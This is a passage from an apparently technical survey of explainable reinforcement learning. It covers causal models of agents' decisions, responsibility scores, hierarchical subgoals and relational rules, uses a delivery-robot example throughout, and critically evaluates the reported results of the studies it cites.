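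Even an agent with a perfect predictive model may not know what causes what. Suppose crowds and noise in a hall always rise together. A robot can plan for every goal in that building without knowing which causes the other, because its predictions are the same either way. But it needs to know once something changes, such as when a fan makes noise in an empty hall. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) concludes that an agent that still performs well after such changes must have learned a causal model. We can't assume the same of a robot trained for one task in one building.

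Researchers can also look for the variables inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) searched the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, for concepts that a planner would need. They then changed that activity and found that the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. To run the same test on the delivery robot, researchers would look for a signal that tracks the number of people ahead, alter it, and check whether the robot switches routes. If it did, that would support "to meet 0 people rather than 6" as an explanation of the robot's own decision.

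Nashed and Goldman avoid the problem by modelling a different set of causes. Their structural causal model represents the calculation that produces the policy, with rewards, transition probabilities and the values of states as its variables. For the delivery robot, it would contain the two sums that give the values 4 and 6. Without the collision penalty the robot would take the hall, so the penalty is a cause of the choice. In the action influence model, delivery was the goal, but if the delivery reward were zero, the corridor would be worth −4 and the hall −5, and the robot would still prefer the corridor.

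The formal definition of a cause is broader than this test because it allows other variables to change as well. If the collision penalty were 12 instead of 30, the choice of route would depend on the delivery reward, so the delivery reward also counts as a cause. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to estimate how responsible each variable is for an action.

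This approach suits agents that calculate their policy from known rewards and probabilities. A neural network trained by trial and error has no explicit transition probabilities to put in the graph, as also noted in the 2025 extension. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead disturbs a trained policy's actions at random while it runs, and learns a simple causal model of how the disturbances affect the total reward. This model is specific to the policy, and it revealed biases and failures in tests that included a table-tennis robot. It explains why a policy succeeds or fails, but not why the policy selects one action over another.

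## Can the causal graph be learned instead of drawn by hand?

A person has to draw the graph of an action influence model, and the model's equations describe the environment, not the agent's choices. The StarCraft II graph has nine variables and four actions, so its designer has to accept or reject 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 possible arrows. With 20 variables and 10 actions, there would be 3,800. The first improvement to the method kept the hand-drawn graph and added a model of the agent's choices.

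### Adding the agent's choices

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* starts from explanations that people wrote themselves. Thirty participants watched a StarCraft II agent, predicted its next actions and wrote 240 explanations of its behaviour. They mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game most often, followed by future events, as in building barracks in order to train soldiers later. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The paper calls B the distal action.

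The method fits a small decision tree to records of the agent's states and actions and uses it as a surrogate for the policy. To answer a "why" question, a program follows the tree to the action, notes which variables the tree tests along the path, and keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain in the graph. In one example, the tree tests army size and the number of barracks before reaching "build a supply depot". Only army size lies on the causal chain from depots to destroyed enemies, so the explanation is that the army has 4 units and the goal is to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

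To answer a "why not" question, the program changes a variable that the tree tests until it just crosses the tree's threshold. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks and the tree would build another only if there were 2 or fewer. The program lowers the number to 1.99, checks that the tree now chooses barracks, and reports both the actual value, 3, and the counterfactual value, 1.99. The counterfactual value needs rounding, but it has a clear source in the tree's threshold, unlike the counterfactual values in the original method.

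This change would improve the delivery robot's explanations. Suppose the crowd in the hall varies from day to day and each person adds one in sixty to the risk of a collision. The robot then prefers the hall when it contains fewer than three people, and a tree fitted to its choices would split at that threshold. If the graph puts the crowd on the causal chain to delivery, the explanation is that the robot avoided the hall because six people were in it, and would have gone through the hall if there had been two.

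A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action, meaning the later action that the current one makes possible. The program includes it in the explanation if it belongs to the same causal chain. This produces sentences such as "The army is smaller than it should be, so the agent trains marines to enable an attack."

In the study with 90 people, participants who saw distal explanations answered 60% of the questions correctly in the battle scenario, 80% in the rescue mission and 81% in the collaborative task, where they had to choose their own next action to support the agent. Only the last figure was significantly higher than with ordinary causal explanations, which reached 50% in that task. Participants probably did better there because they knew the agent's later action and could prepare for it, though the researchers leave the reason open. The method still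 needs a hand-drawn graph, which may be infeasible in larger tasks.

### Finding links with independence tests

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* learns both the graph and the equations from the agent's experience. Someone still has to divide the state into variables and supply the reward function. Every arrow runs from a state or action variable at the current step to a variable at the next step, so the direction of each arrow is already known and the method only has to determine which arrows exist.

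The method uses conditional independence tests because two variables can be correlated without either causing the other. For example, the StarCraft agent builds more supply depots as the game goes on, so the number of depots rises with the game clock. The method draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the first still helps to predict the second when all the other current variables are known. The clock doesn't help to predict the later number of depots once the current number and what the agent is building are known, so the method draws no arrow from the clock to the depots.

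A small neural network then learns the equation for each next-step variable, using only the variables with arrows into it. At this stage, one graph covers all actions. To find the links that matter under a particular action, the method uses attention weights, which are numbers saying how much a network draws on each input:

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_m exp(k_m · q))

Here k_i is a learned vector for state variable i, q is a vector computed from the action, and the sum covers all state variables with arrows into the variable being predicted. The 1 in the denominator reserves a share of the weight for the action itself. A link counts as present under an action if its weight exceeds a threshold τ. For the robot, the crowd in the hall should get a high weight under "take the hall" and almost none under "take the corridor".

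Because q can come from any action, the method also handles continuous actions, such as an engine's throttle. But the weights depend only on the action, so they can't show that a link matters in some states and not in others.

To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely course of events for a few steps and traces all paths from the present state to the rewards. In one test, where the task was to produce as many marines as possible in StarCraft II, the explanation for building supply depots was that they would lead to more barracks and, after four steps, to six new marines and a reward of 6. Such a simulation would again leave out the robot's collision, but the graph would still have an arrow from the crowd to collisions.

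The researchers measured accuracy in an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and many misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true causal structure. Learning a separate graph for each action reached 97.0%, and using attention weights without independence tests reached 90.0%. These differences are larger than they look, because only 26 of the 100 possible links exist in the environment's equations. If every possible link counts equally, a graph with no links would score 74%.

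Without the tests, attention alone gave the game clock in the marine task a weight of about 0.78 as an influence on the number of depots. This would lead to the wrong explanation that there are four depots because the time is 140.

### Using the same model for learning

The researchers also trained agents on experience simulated by the causal model. These agents learned faster than agents without a model in CartPole and in a lunar lander with discrete controls, and they reached higher scores in the marine task. In a version of the lander with continuous controls, scores were similar but learning was steadier. In all four tasks, the results were close to those obtained with models that use every input for every prediction.

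An explanation's faithfulness can depend on whether the agent was trained in the model that produces it. If a model exaggerated the hall's danger, a robot trained in that model would learn to avoid the hall because of the exaggerated risk, and an explanation from the same model would show that risk. A model fitted after training could not have influenced the agent's choices.

However, training an agent and explaining it may call for different graphs. The independence test has its own threshold, η. The paper is inconsistent about whether a smaller η is stricter, but its proof treats it that way, like an ordinary significance level. The researchers set η to 0.05 to explain a trained lander with continuous controls, but to 0.4 to train an agent on the same task. If η works like a significance level, a test at 0.4 would keep about 40% of the arrows that should not exist. The extra inputs may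 do little harm to predictions, but they make explanations misleading. The marine task is better evidence that one model can serve both purposes, because the researchers used 0.15 throughout.

### Estimating the size of each effect

Independence tests become slow as the number of variables grows. In CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how strongly each variable affects each of the others. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game whose raw state has 6,912 numbers. Experts reduce these numbers to features a player would recognise, such as the number of friendly barracks or enemy workers.

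A program replays games by the trained agent and records the features whenever one of them changes. For each ordered pair, such as barracks and ranged units, it fits a model that predicts the next change in the second feature from the first and all the others. The model, called Bayesian additive regression trees, adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible predictions. The program then makes two predictions that differ only in the suspected cause:

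effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here 1 means a raised number of barracks, 0 means an average number, and x is the other features, which stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the sampled effects lie on the same side of zero.

The global graph contains the arrows that hold across all recorded games. A local model applies the same fitted trees to a single moment and gives each arrow a sign and a size. In one position, it linked friendly barracks to more ranged units, and ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from newly built barracks destroyed a heavy unit.

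Zhang and colleagues tested whether local models match the agent's behaviour by adding the agent's action as a variable and predicting it from its direct causes. The table also compares how long their method took to build the global graph with the times for PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
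| | accuracy | accuracy | accuracy | time | time | time |
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

CausalXRL did better than a plain decision tree in every task except CartPole, the simplest of the four. This is weak evidence that the causal graph helps, because CausalXRL sums the predictions of many trees, which usually works better than a single tree and may explain the whole gain. A comparison with the same kind of model without a graph would have been more informative. The test also left out every state in which the local model found no cause for the action, and the paper does not report how many there were.

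The time savings grow with the number of features n. CausalXRL considers each pair once, so its work grows with n², while the work for the independence tests grows with n^(k+2) in the worst case, where k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the true graph. With k = 4, doubling the number of features multiplies the work by 4 in CausalXRL and by up to 64 in the tests. The reported half second may exclude some of the fitting, because 14 features form 182 ordered pairs, which would leave under 3 milliseconds to fit each model.

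Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the method. They answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in a game, some with a local causal model and others without one. Without the model, they could look back at earlier states and see an importance score for each feature. They answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the model and 4 of 8 without it.

Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory evidence, and the sample is very small. If all 16 answers were independent and the model made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Some questions also closely matched what the graph shows. For example, one asked which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player could look for the answer among the arrows leaving "enemy heavy units".

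The graphs were not always easy to read. One showed friendly heavy units and ranged units each reducing the number of the other. One player thought this was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it was a trade-off in production.

Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. The graphs also reflect the rules of the game and the opponent's policy. For example, an arrow from barracks to ranged units reflects both the rule that barracks produce ranged units and the agent's choice to produce them, while arrows between enemy units depend partly on what the opponent chooses. Retraining the agent could therefore change the graph even if the rules stayed the same, and the graph would not show which arrows depend on the agent's policy.

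### Starting from the decision problem

When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, Nashed and colleagues don't need to search for causal links, because the equations that produce the policy determine the arrows in the causal graph. They therefore can't mistake a correlation for a cause, and only have to find which variables mattered to a decision and how much.

The delivery robot prefers the corridor as long as the delivery reward plus the size of the collision penalty exceeds 40 times the size of the step penalty. With the actual values, the sum is 10 + 30 = 40 and the threshold is 20. As before, the collision penalty is a cause by itself, but the delivery reward is a cause only if the collision penalty is also reduced.

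Responsibility expresses this difference as a number:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + |W|)

W is the set of other variables that must also change. The collision penalty has a responsibility of 1, and the delivery reward has a responsibility of ½. The step cost also has a responsibility of 1, because raising it above 1 reverses the choice.

This score does not show whether most changes to a variable would reverse the decision or only extreme ones. The MeanRESP algorithm therefore tries many alternative values and averages the results. The average depends on which values the designers consider possible. If these are collision penalties of 0, 5, 15 and 30, two of the four would send the robot into the hall, and the penalty scores 0.5. If they are only 20, 25 and 30, none would, and the penalty is no longer a cause by itself.

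In one case study, a simulated robot could reach four goals with different rewards and had to avoid breaking down on the way. When it turned left, MeanRESP identified two rewards as causes, with scores of 0.55 and 0.30. The designers then changed the reward for a repair from −1 to +2. The robot still turned left, but the second reward was no longer a cause, because the robot now planned to collect the repair reward repeatedly and would never visit the goal that gave the second reward. This change in the explanation revealed that the repair reward was badly designed.

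Exact computation is feasible only for small problems, because the program must go through combinations of variables and their values. For 10 states and 2 actions, the worst-case bound for the paper's basic exact algorithm exceeds 10²¹ steps. Real problems are usually easier, since most states lead to only a few others. Designers can also vary one underlying number, such as the chance that a wheel slips, instead of varying every transition probability separately.

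MeanRESP can also sample the alternatives at random. This version can miss causes, but it never reports a false one, because it reports a cause only after finding a change that reversed the decision. After n samples, the expected chance of missing a cause with score ρ is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 50 samples, this bound is about 0.5% for a score of 0.1 and 61% for a score of 0.01, so the causes missed tend to be minor.

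MeanRESP also works on a neural network, but then it can only vary the network's inputs. It could show that the robot would switch routes if the hall were empty, but not whether the collision penalty or the delivery reward was responsible. Even with a full model of the decision problem, the framework explains the robot's choices but not their outcomes. If the robot entered the hall and hit someone, MeanRESP would show why the robot entered but not why the collision happened.

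In the first of two user studies, participants significantly preferred these explanations to those of existing methods that use rules of thumb instead of a formal definition of cause. The second examined whether the type of explanation people prefer depends on how much control they have over a self-driving car. Neither study measured participants' understanding.

### What makes a learned link causal?

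When nobody can write down an agent's decision problem, the links have to be learned from data, and they are causal only under certain assumptions. The most important is that the variables include every confounder, such as the wet floor in the hall. Zhang and colleagues assume that their features include every relevant variable. They added the game clock to help meet this assumption, since many things happen at similar stages of a game. But a clock would not help the robot's engineers if cleaners washed the floor at irregular times.

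The causal world model also assumes that the next-step variables are independent of each other given the current state and action. The robot's last step in the hall violates this assumption, because a collision prevents the delivery. A model that treats the two events as independent would correctly predict a 90% chance of delivery and a 10% chance of collision. But it would also predict a 9% chance that the robot collides and delivers on the same trip, which is impossible. Its graph could contain arrows from the crowd to both events, but not the arrow from collision to failed delivery, which is needed to explain why the delivery failed.

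Another assumption, causal faithfulness, is that causal effects don't exactly cancel each other out. The paper notes that exact cancellation is very unlikely in general. But a well-trained agent may have learned to produce it. If the robot slowed down just enough in thicker crowds to keep its collision rate constant, and nobody recorded its speed, the data would show no link between crowd density and collisions.

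The data must also contain enough variation. In the marine task, the learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the method could not learn the link from the data. In the continuous lunar lander, the graph had no arrows into the variable for coming to rest. The missing arrows don't support the paper's conclusion that resting is not an important consideration for the agent, because an agent can aim for something that seldom happens in the data.

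A different failure occurs when two variables always change together. If crowds and noise in the hall always rise and fall together, neither adds anything to a prediction once the other is known, so an independence test rejects the arrows from both. A trained agent creates the same problem between its state and its actions. For example, a robot that always avoids a crowded hall leaves no data about trips through one. The lunar lander data came from a policy with added noise, which reduces this problem but also makes the agent act slightly differently than it normally would.

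A stricter threshold reduces false arrows but also removes true ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised their threshold from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from the MicroRTS graph. One ran from the friendly base to friendly workers, and another from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units. Both are true, because in the game only a base can produce workers and only barracks can produce heavy units.

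Finally, the variables must suit the question. If a feature counts everyone in the hall, including people behind a railing, its estimated effect is an average over people who can be hit and people who can't, and no algorithm can separate the two groups afterwards. Both learning methods rely on people to choose the variables, and Zhang and colleagues expect difficulties with hundreds of variables.

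A simulator may make the graph unnecessary. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes no causal structure and needs only a probabilistic model that predicts future states. The method samples alternative versions of events from this model and uses them to rank the causes of a decision, so the ranking is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

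With a simulator, engineers can also test an arrow directly. To test the arrow from crowd to collision, they could place random numbers of people in the hall, force the robot through it and count the collisions. This requires no assumption about hidden causes. To test whether the crowd influences the robot's choice, they could leave the hall as it is, change only the number of people in the robot's input and see whether it picks another route.

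## Does dividing a task into subtasks explain the agent?

A user who watches the robot turn left, roll forward and turn again may want to know what these movements are for. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent is designed with a higher policy that picks a subtask, such as crossing by the corridor, and a lower policy that picks the movements to carry it out. The subtask therefore explains what each movement is for.

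Researchers often formalize a subtask as an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, defines an option by the states in which it may start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each state. The robot's option "cross by the corridor" could start at the junction, steer the robot along the corridor, and stop at the far door. In a related design, a "manager" sets a subgoal and rewards a "worker" for reaching it. Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of hierarchies, but add that only some methods provide it.

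### Skills with names

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained an agent to handle coloured blocks in the video game Minecraft. The agent had to find a block, get it, put it down, or stack two blocks of the same colour. With six colours, this made 24 tasks, each with a two-word name such as "get blue". The agent saw the game as images and had eight basic actions for moving, turning, picking up and putting down.

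It learns the four skills in stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the base policy for the next. From the second stage onwards, the agent has four components:

- The base policy performs tasks from earlier stages.
- The instruction policy picks the name of an earlier task for the base policy to perform.
- The augmented flat policy picks a basic action directly.
- The switch policy decides whether to give an instruction or act directly.

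To stack two blue blocks, for example, the top level gives the instructions "get blue", "find blue" and "put blue". The level that carries out "get blue" can give the instruction "find blue" and then act directly, so a user can read the plan at several levels of detail.

The base policy receives these names as inputs, so the names that the user reads also help determine what the agent does. A surrogate's explanation does not affect the agent's behaviour.

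The agent also learns a temporal grammar, a table of how likely each instruction or direct action is to follow another. It estimates the table from successful episodes and multiplies its policies' probabilities by those in the table. Suppose the instruction policy gives "find blue" 40% and "put blue" 60%, while the grammar gives them 90% and 10%. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the agent picks "find blue" 86% of the time. The main influence on this choice is the order that worked in the past, which an explanation based only on what the agent sees now would leave out.

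People choose which skills to teach at each stage, which Puiutta and Veith describe as weak supervision. These choices also give the task names their meaning, because someone decided that "get blue" was a useful task and defined a reward for it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and loses 0.5 for an impossible instruction, such as finding a block that isn't there. At each new stage, it first practises giving instructions for the old tasks, then starts on the new ones once its average reward exceeds 0.9.

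Shu and colleagues compared this agent with a flat policy, which chooses a basic action directly from the image and task name. Both started from the same policy for finding blocks. When they learned to get blocks as well, the hierarchical agent converged within 22,000 episodes. The flat policy's average reward was still below 0.8 at that point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another test, both agents trained with only the target block in the room and then had to pick it out from several. The hierarchical agent succeeded 94% of the time and the flat one 29%. Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to the "find" skill, which already distinguishes between blocks and which the hierarchical agent reuses. They also removed the wall between two small rooms to make a bigger one:

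| Task | Small room, hierarchical | Small room, flat | Big room, hierarchical | Big room, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 96.5% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | – | 61.3% | – |

There are no stacking figures for the flat policy because it had not adequately learned the full set of tasks after four days of training. According to Shu and colleagues, the hierarchical agent did better in the big room mainly because it repeats an instruction until it succeeds. The plan "find blue, find blue" correctly shows the repetition, but not why the first attempt failed. The agent still failed to find the block in more than a quarter of the big-room trials, so a skill's name is more reliable as a description of what the agent is attempting than as a prediction of the result.

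The evidence for interpretability consists of sample plans. In one, the agent skips "find" because it is already standing in front of the block. Shu and colleagues did not test whether such plans help people understand or predict the agent.

### Subgoals as points in space

A subgoal can also be a position instead of a phrase. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) trained simulated robots using a higher policy that proposes where an object should go next and a lower policy that tries to move it there. A robot arm had to push a cube across a table or lift it to a point in the air, and a robot hand with 20 controls had to turn a block to a given orientation.

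The lower policy learns to reach nearby goals more easily than distant ones, so the first subgoals in training are random points close to the object. The higher policy gradually takes over choosing subgoals as it learns which ones are useful. The last subgoal is always the real goal, because training was inefficient when the agent never attempted it. Both policies also learn from failures through hindsight experience replay. If the arm pushes the cube to the wrong place, this technique treats that place as if it had been the goal.

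Over five training runs, Dot-to-Dot was slightly slower to learn to push the cube than a non-hierarchical agent with hindsight replay, and slightly faster to learn to lift it. The same basic learning algorithm without hindsight replay failed at both tasks. The hierarchy therefore made little difference to learning speed on these tasks. Beyret and colleagues show one episode for the hand and give no success rate.

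In the arm tasks, the trained agent placed its subgoal about halfway between the cube and the goal. The researchers put the cube and the goal in opposite corners of the table and drew a heat map of the higher policy's Q-value for each possible subgoal. Early in training, the values were nearly equal, but slightly higher close to the goal. After training, they differed much more and were highest in the middle.

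Beyret and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a notion of distance that accounts for friction and the dynamics of pushing. The map is more informative than a single dot because it shows which subgoals the agent rejected and by how much. But an agent that preferred two short pushes to one long one would also choose the halfway point. A better test of the claim about friction would make part of the table rougher and check whether the peak moves.

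The hand missed its first subgoal in the time allowed but still reached the final goal, because the attempt had brought the block closer to it. The subgoal helped control the hand, but the explanation "the hand will first turn the block to this position" would have been wrong. Beyret and colleagues suggest that future subgoals could merely point the agent in a useful direction, which might make them even less reliable as predictions. They did not test whether people find the subgoals or the heat maps helpful.

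### Why the corridor?

Suppose the delivery robot's higher policy chooses between the two routes and its lower policy controls the wheels. When a user asks why the robot is moving, it can answer "Cross by the corridor, then move forward". This answer is faithful because the lower policy acts on that subgoal, and it lets the user predict the next eight steps.

However, dividing the task into subtasks doesn't explain why the robot prefers the corridor. The higher policy compares the total reward expected from each route, and those totals are still 6 and 4. Each level explains only the one below it, so the top level remains unexplained. Adding "deliver the parcel" as a higher goal wouldn't help, because the robot can deliver it by either route.

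Some hierarchical methods split the Q-value by subtask. Klissarov and colleagues describe MAXQ, a framework from 1998 in which the value of choosing subtask i in state s is

Q(s, i) = V_i(s) + C(s, i)

V_i(s) is the reward expected during the subtask, and C(s, i) is the reward expected afterwards, until the larger task ends. If the robot earns its delivery reward in a separate hand-over after the crossing, the expected reward splits as follows.

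| Route | Crossing | Hand-over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hall | −5 | 9 | 4 |

The corridor is better by 1 at each stage, so the hall would be the worse route even if the delivery were worth nothing. But the table doesn't show the trade-off between energy and collisions, because both are part of the crossing. Splitting the reward by type shows that trade-off, but no longer separates the stages.

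The two kinds of information can complement each other. One step before the junction, the robot's collision score for moving ahead is 0. A user who sees only this score can't tell whether the robot predicts no collisions in the hall or plans not to enter it. The subgoal "cross by the corridor" shows that it plans not to enter the hall.

A hierarchy can also improve forecasts. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, a model that predicts the result of a whole option needs fewer predictions to cover the same period, so fewer errors accumulate. The robot could predict the end of the corridor in one step instead of eight, but the forecast would leave out what happens on the way, such as the people the robot meets.

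Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, give each subtask its own success probabilities, calculated from a memory of training episodes. Their agent is a spaceship on a 10 × 10 grid that must escape from a corner with four black holes, collect a shield, and then enter a wormhole. In one example, a user asks why the ship went down instead of left. The answer, generated from a template, is that going left would have given only a 25% chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 60% for going down.

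These percentages describe the ship's behaviour in training, when its exploration rate was 0.7, which normally means that 70% of moves are random. The grid itself involves no chance, and the trained ship has learned a safe path that continues downwards, so after this move it would escape every time. The 60% reflects random mistakes made during training.

For the whole mission, Muñoz and colleagues average the probabilities from the three subtasks. But the ship must complete all three, so the probabilities should be multiplied instead. With probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, the ship would complete the mission 43% of the time, but the average is 77%. The average can also be too low. Entering the wormhole with the shield always completes the mission, yet no action scores 100% in the averaged table.

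The designers fixed the order of the subtasks, so the ship never chooses between them. Its probabilities can be used to compare movements within a subtask, but not to explain why an agent prefers one subtask to another, which is what the delivery robot's user wants to know. Muñoz and colleagues did not test their explanations on users.

Another approach makes the higher policy readable. *SkillTree* (2024) uses a decision tree to choose from a limited set of learned skills. For the robot, such a tree would again split at three people in the hall. The user would see the condition behind the choice, but not the rewards and risks that determined the threshold.

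### When a program finds the subgoals

In the Minecraft and spaceship tasks, people decided how to divide the work. A program can also look for subgoals itself. One family of methods searches for bottlenecks, which are small groups of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway between two rooms. An early measure, diverse density, compares successful and failed trips:

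DD(s) = Π₊ P(s ∈ τ) × Π₋ [1 − P(s ∈ τ)]

Here P(s ∈ τ) is the share of trip τ that the agent spends in state s. The first product covers successful trips and the second covers failed ones. A state scores highly if the agent visits it on every successful trip and avoids it on failed ones.

If the robot's successful training trips used both routes, every place found only in the corridor or only in the hall would be missing from some trips. Each of these places would score zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Only places that both routes share, such as the junction and the destination, could become subgoals. "Reach the junction" is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why the robot took the corridor. If the program were given only the trained robot's trips, places in the corridor would score too, so the subgoals it finds depend on which trips it is given.

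Bottlenecks are at least places that people can recognise. Other methods identify each skill by a number or a vector and, as Klissarov and colleagues explain, require only that different skills produce distinguishable behaviour. Skill 7 might be a slow curve that ends near a wall, which could be useful to the robot without matching anything people have a word for. Someone would have to watch the skill in many situations and invent a name, and that name would be a post hoc explanation that might not fit the next situation. *SkillTree* avoids continuous skill spaces because they make skills hard to control and explain, but limiting the number of skills does not give them meanings.

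A hierarchical agent may have no separate subgoal to show. Klissarov and colleagues define hierarchical reinforcement learning by how an agent learns, not by its architecture, so a single network can count as hierarchical even if its subgoals exist only implicitly in its parameters. Their overview rates 15 families of discovery methods on what researchers in this area usually look for: exploration, transfer to new tasks, and credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a result). It does not rate them on interpretability, although it notes that subgoals written as programs or in ordinary language are often interpretable.

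Even a well-named subgoal leaves the lower policy unexplained. If the robot swerves in the corridor, the subgoal "cross by the corridor" doesn't explain why. In Minecraft, a neural network carries out "find blue" from images, and the plan doesn't show what in the image made it turn left. An engineer investigating a steering fault would need another method to explain the lower policy.

### The cost of keeping to a plan

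A fixed hierarchy can also make the agent perform worse, because a better policy may exist outside those the hierarchy allows. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) uses the term *hierarchical optimality* to mean that a policy is the best of those the hierarchy allows. Klissarov and colleagues add that a badly matched hierarchy can slow learning.

Suppose the hall is empty half the time, and the robot has to take one step inside to see whether it is. Crossing an empty hall earns 8 and crossing a crowded one earns 4. If the robot has to finish any crossing it starts, it earns 6 on average by either route. If it can turn back, it can step into the hall, continue when the hall is empty, and return to the corridor when it is crowded. It then earns 8 half the time and 5 the other half (the corridor's 6 minus 1 for the two extra steps), for an average of 6.5.

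A higher policy that can change the subtask at every step avoids this loss, but its stated intentions become less reliable. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied such an agent playing the cooking game Overcooked-AI with a human partner. At every time step, the agent's manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser". The system told the partner about these choices in text or speech, at most once every six seconds. One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another. The agent stores no reason for switching subtasks, so it cannot explain why it did.

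The 38 participants scored an average of 125 without explanations and 114 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who heard spoken explanations rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made the agent seem like a partner and its announcements seem like commitments, which it then broke. This is plausible, but only ten people heard the spoken version, and the quality of the computer voice may also have affected their ratings. The researchers propose a manager that keeps to its choices for longer. For the delivery robot, that would bring back the loss from having to finish a crossing.

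### Writing preferences about subtasks

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) lets people influence the higher policy through written instructions. A language model turns the instructions into two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask given the previous one, and the other scores actions within a subtask. In a simulated rescue mission, for example, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid danger zones while carrying them. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express the rule about delivery order unless the state records what the agent delivered before.

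The researchers compared these agents with others whose instructions the language model had turned into a single, non-hierarchical reward. The table shows how many of the agents that completed the task followed the instructions about subtasks as well as possible.

| Task | Hierarchical reward | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue mission | 77% | 13% |
| Moving household objects | 88% | 0% |
| Making a salad | 93% | 10% |

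The differences are large, but judging by the percentages, each group probably had only about 8 to 14 agents. Thirty people also watched videos and rated how well the agents followed the instructions. For the rescue mission, the hierarchical agents scored 4.64 out of 5 overall and the others 3.46. The participants could see the instructions, so their ratings don't show whether they could have worked out the agents' reasons without that help.

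Rewards of this kind could still provide part of the reason missing from "cross by the corridor". Suppose a hospital writes "avoid the hall when it is busy", and the language model turns this into a penalty of 3 for choosing a crowded hall. The corridor's advantage would rise from 2 to 5, and a chart could attribute 3 of those points to the hospital's instruction. Qian and colleagues do not produce such explanations. Their method also needs a list of subtasks from the start, and they leave discovering subtasks to future work.

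## Do attention weights show which objects and relations the agent uses?

The announcement "cross by the corridor" doesn't show what in the building made the robot choose that route. Relational methods try to explain the choice by the objects around the agent and the relations between them. In the earliest methods, from around 2000, the policy was a set of logical rules that people could read. Newer methods use neural networks, and researchers try to identify the relations from their attention weights.

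### Rules about objects

In the blocks world, a standard test task, an agent moves blocks one at a time between stacks and the floor. If the state is a list of what lies on block 1, what lies on block 2 and so on, nothing the agent learns about clearing block 1 helps it clear block 2. Relational reinforcement learning instead describes the state with facts about objects, such as above(C, A), which means block C is somewhere above block A. The agent still learns by trial and error, but it stores what it learns as logical rules or trees. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning rules from examples, to derive these from its experience.

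Suppose the goal is to clear block A. One rule is enough for the whole policy:

If block X is above A and nothing lies on X, move X to the floor.

X can be any block, so the rule works for stacks of any height. The rule also serves as the explanation. The agent moved block C because C was above A and had nothing on it.

The agent can also store Q-values in a tree of yes-or-no questions about the objects. This tree is readable too, but can be much longer than the rule. With a reward of 1 for clearing A and a discount factor of 0.9, moving the top block is worth 1 if one block lies above A, 0.9 if there are two, and 0.81 if there are three. Each extra block changes the value, so the tree needs another branch for it.

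The delivery robot's rule could be "if fewer than three people are in the hall, take the hall; otherwise take the corridor". Someone has to supply the terms used in such rules, and a program has to turn camera images into facts. Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are understandable by design, and 12 of them learn policies as rules.

### Letting a network find the relations

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of relations that apply to any object, but had a neural network learn them from images. The network works in four steps:

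1. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers that includes its coordinates. The network treats every cell as an object, even a patch of empty floor.
2. For each cell i, the network computes three vectors: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i.
3. It compares the query of cell i with the key of every cell j, and turns the results into attention weights:

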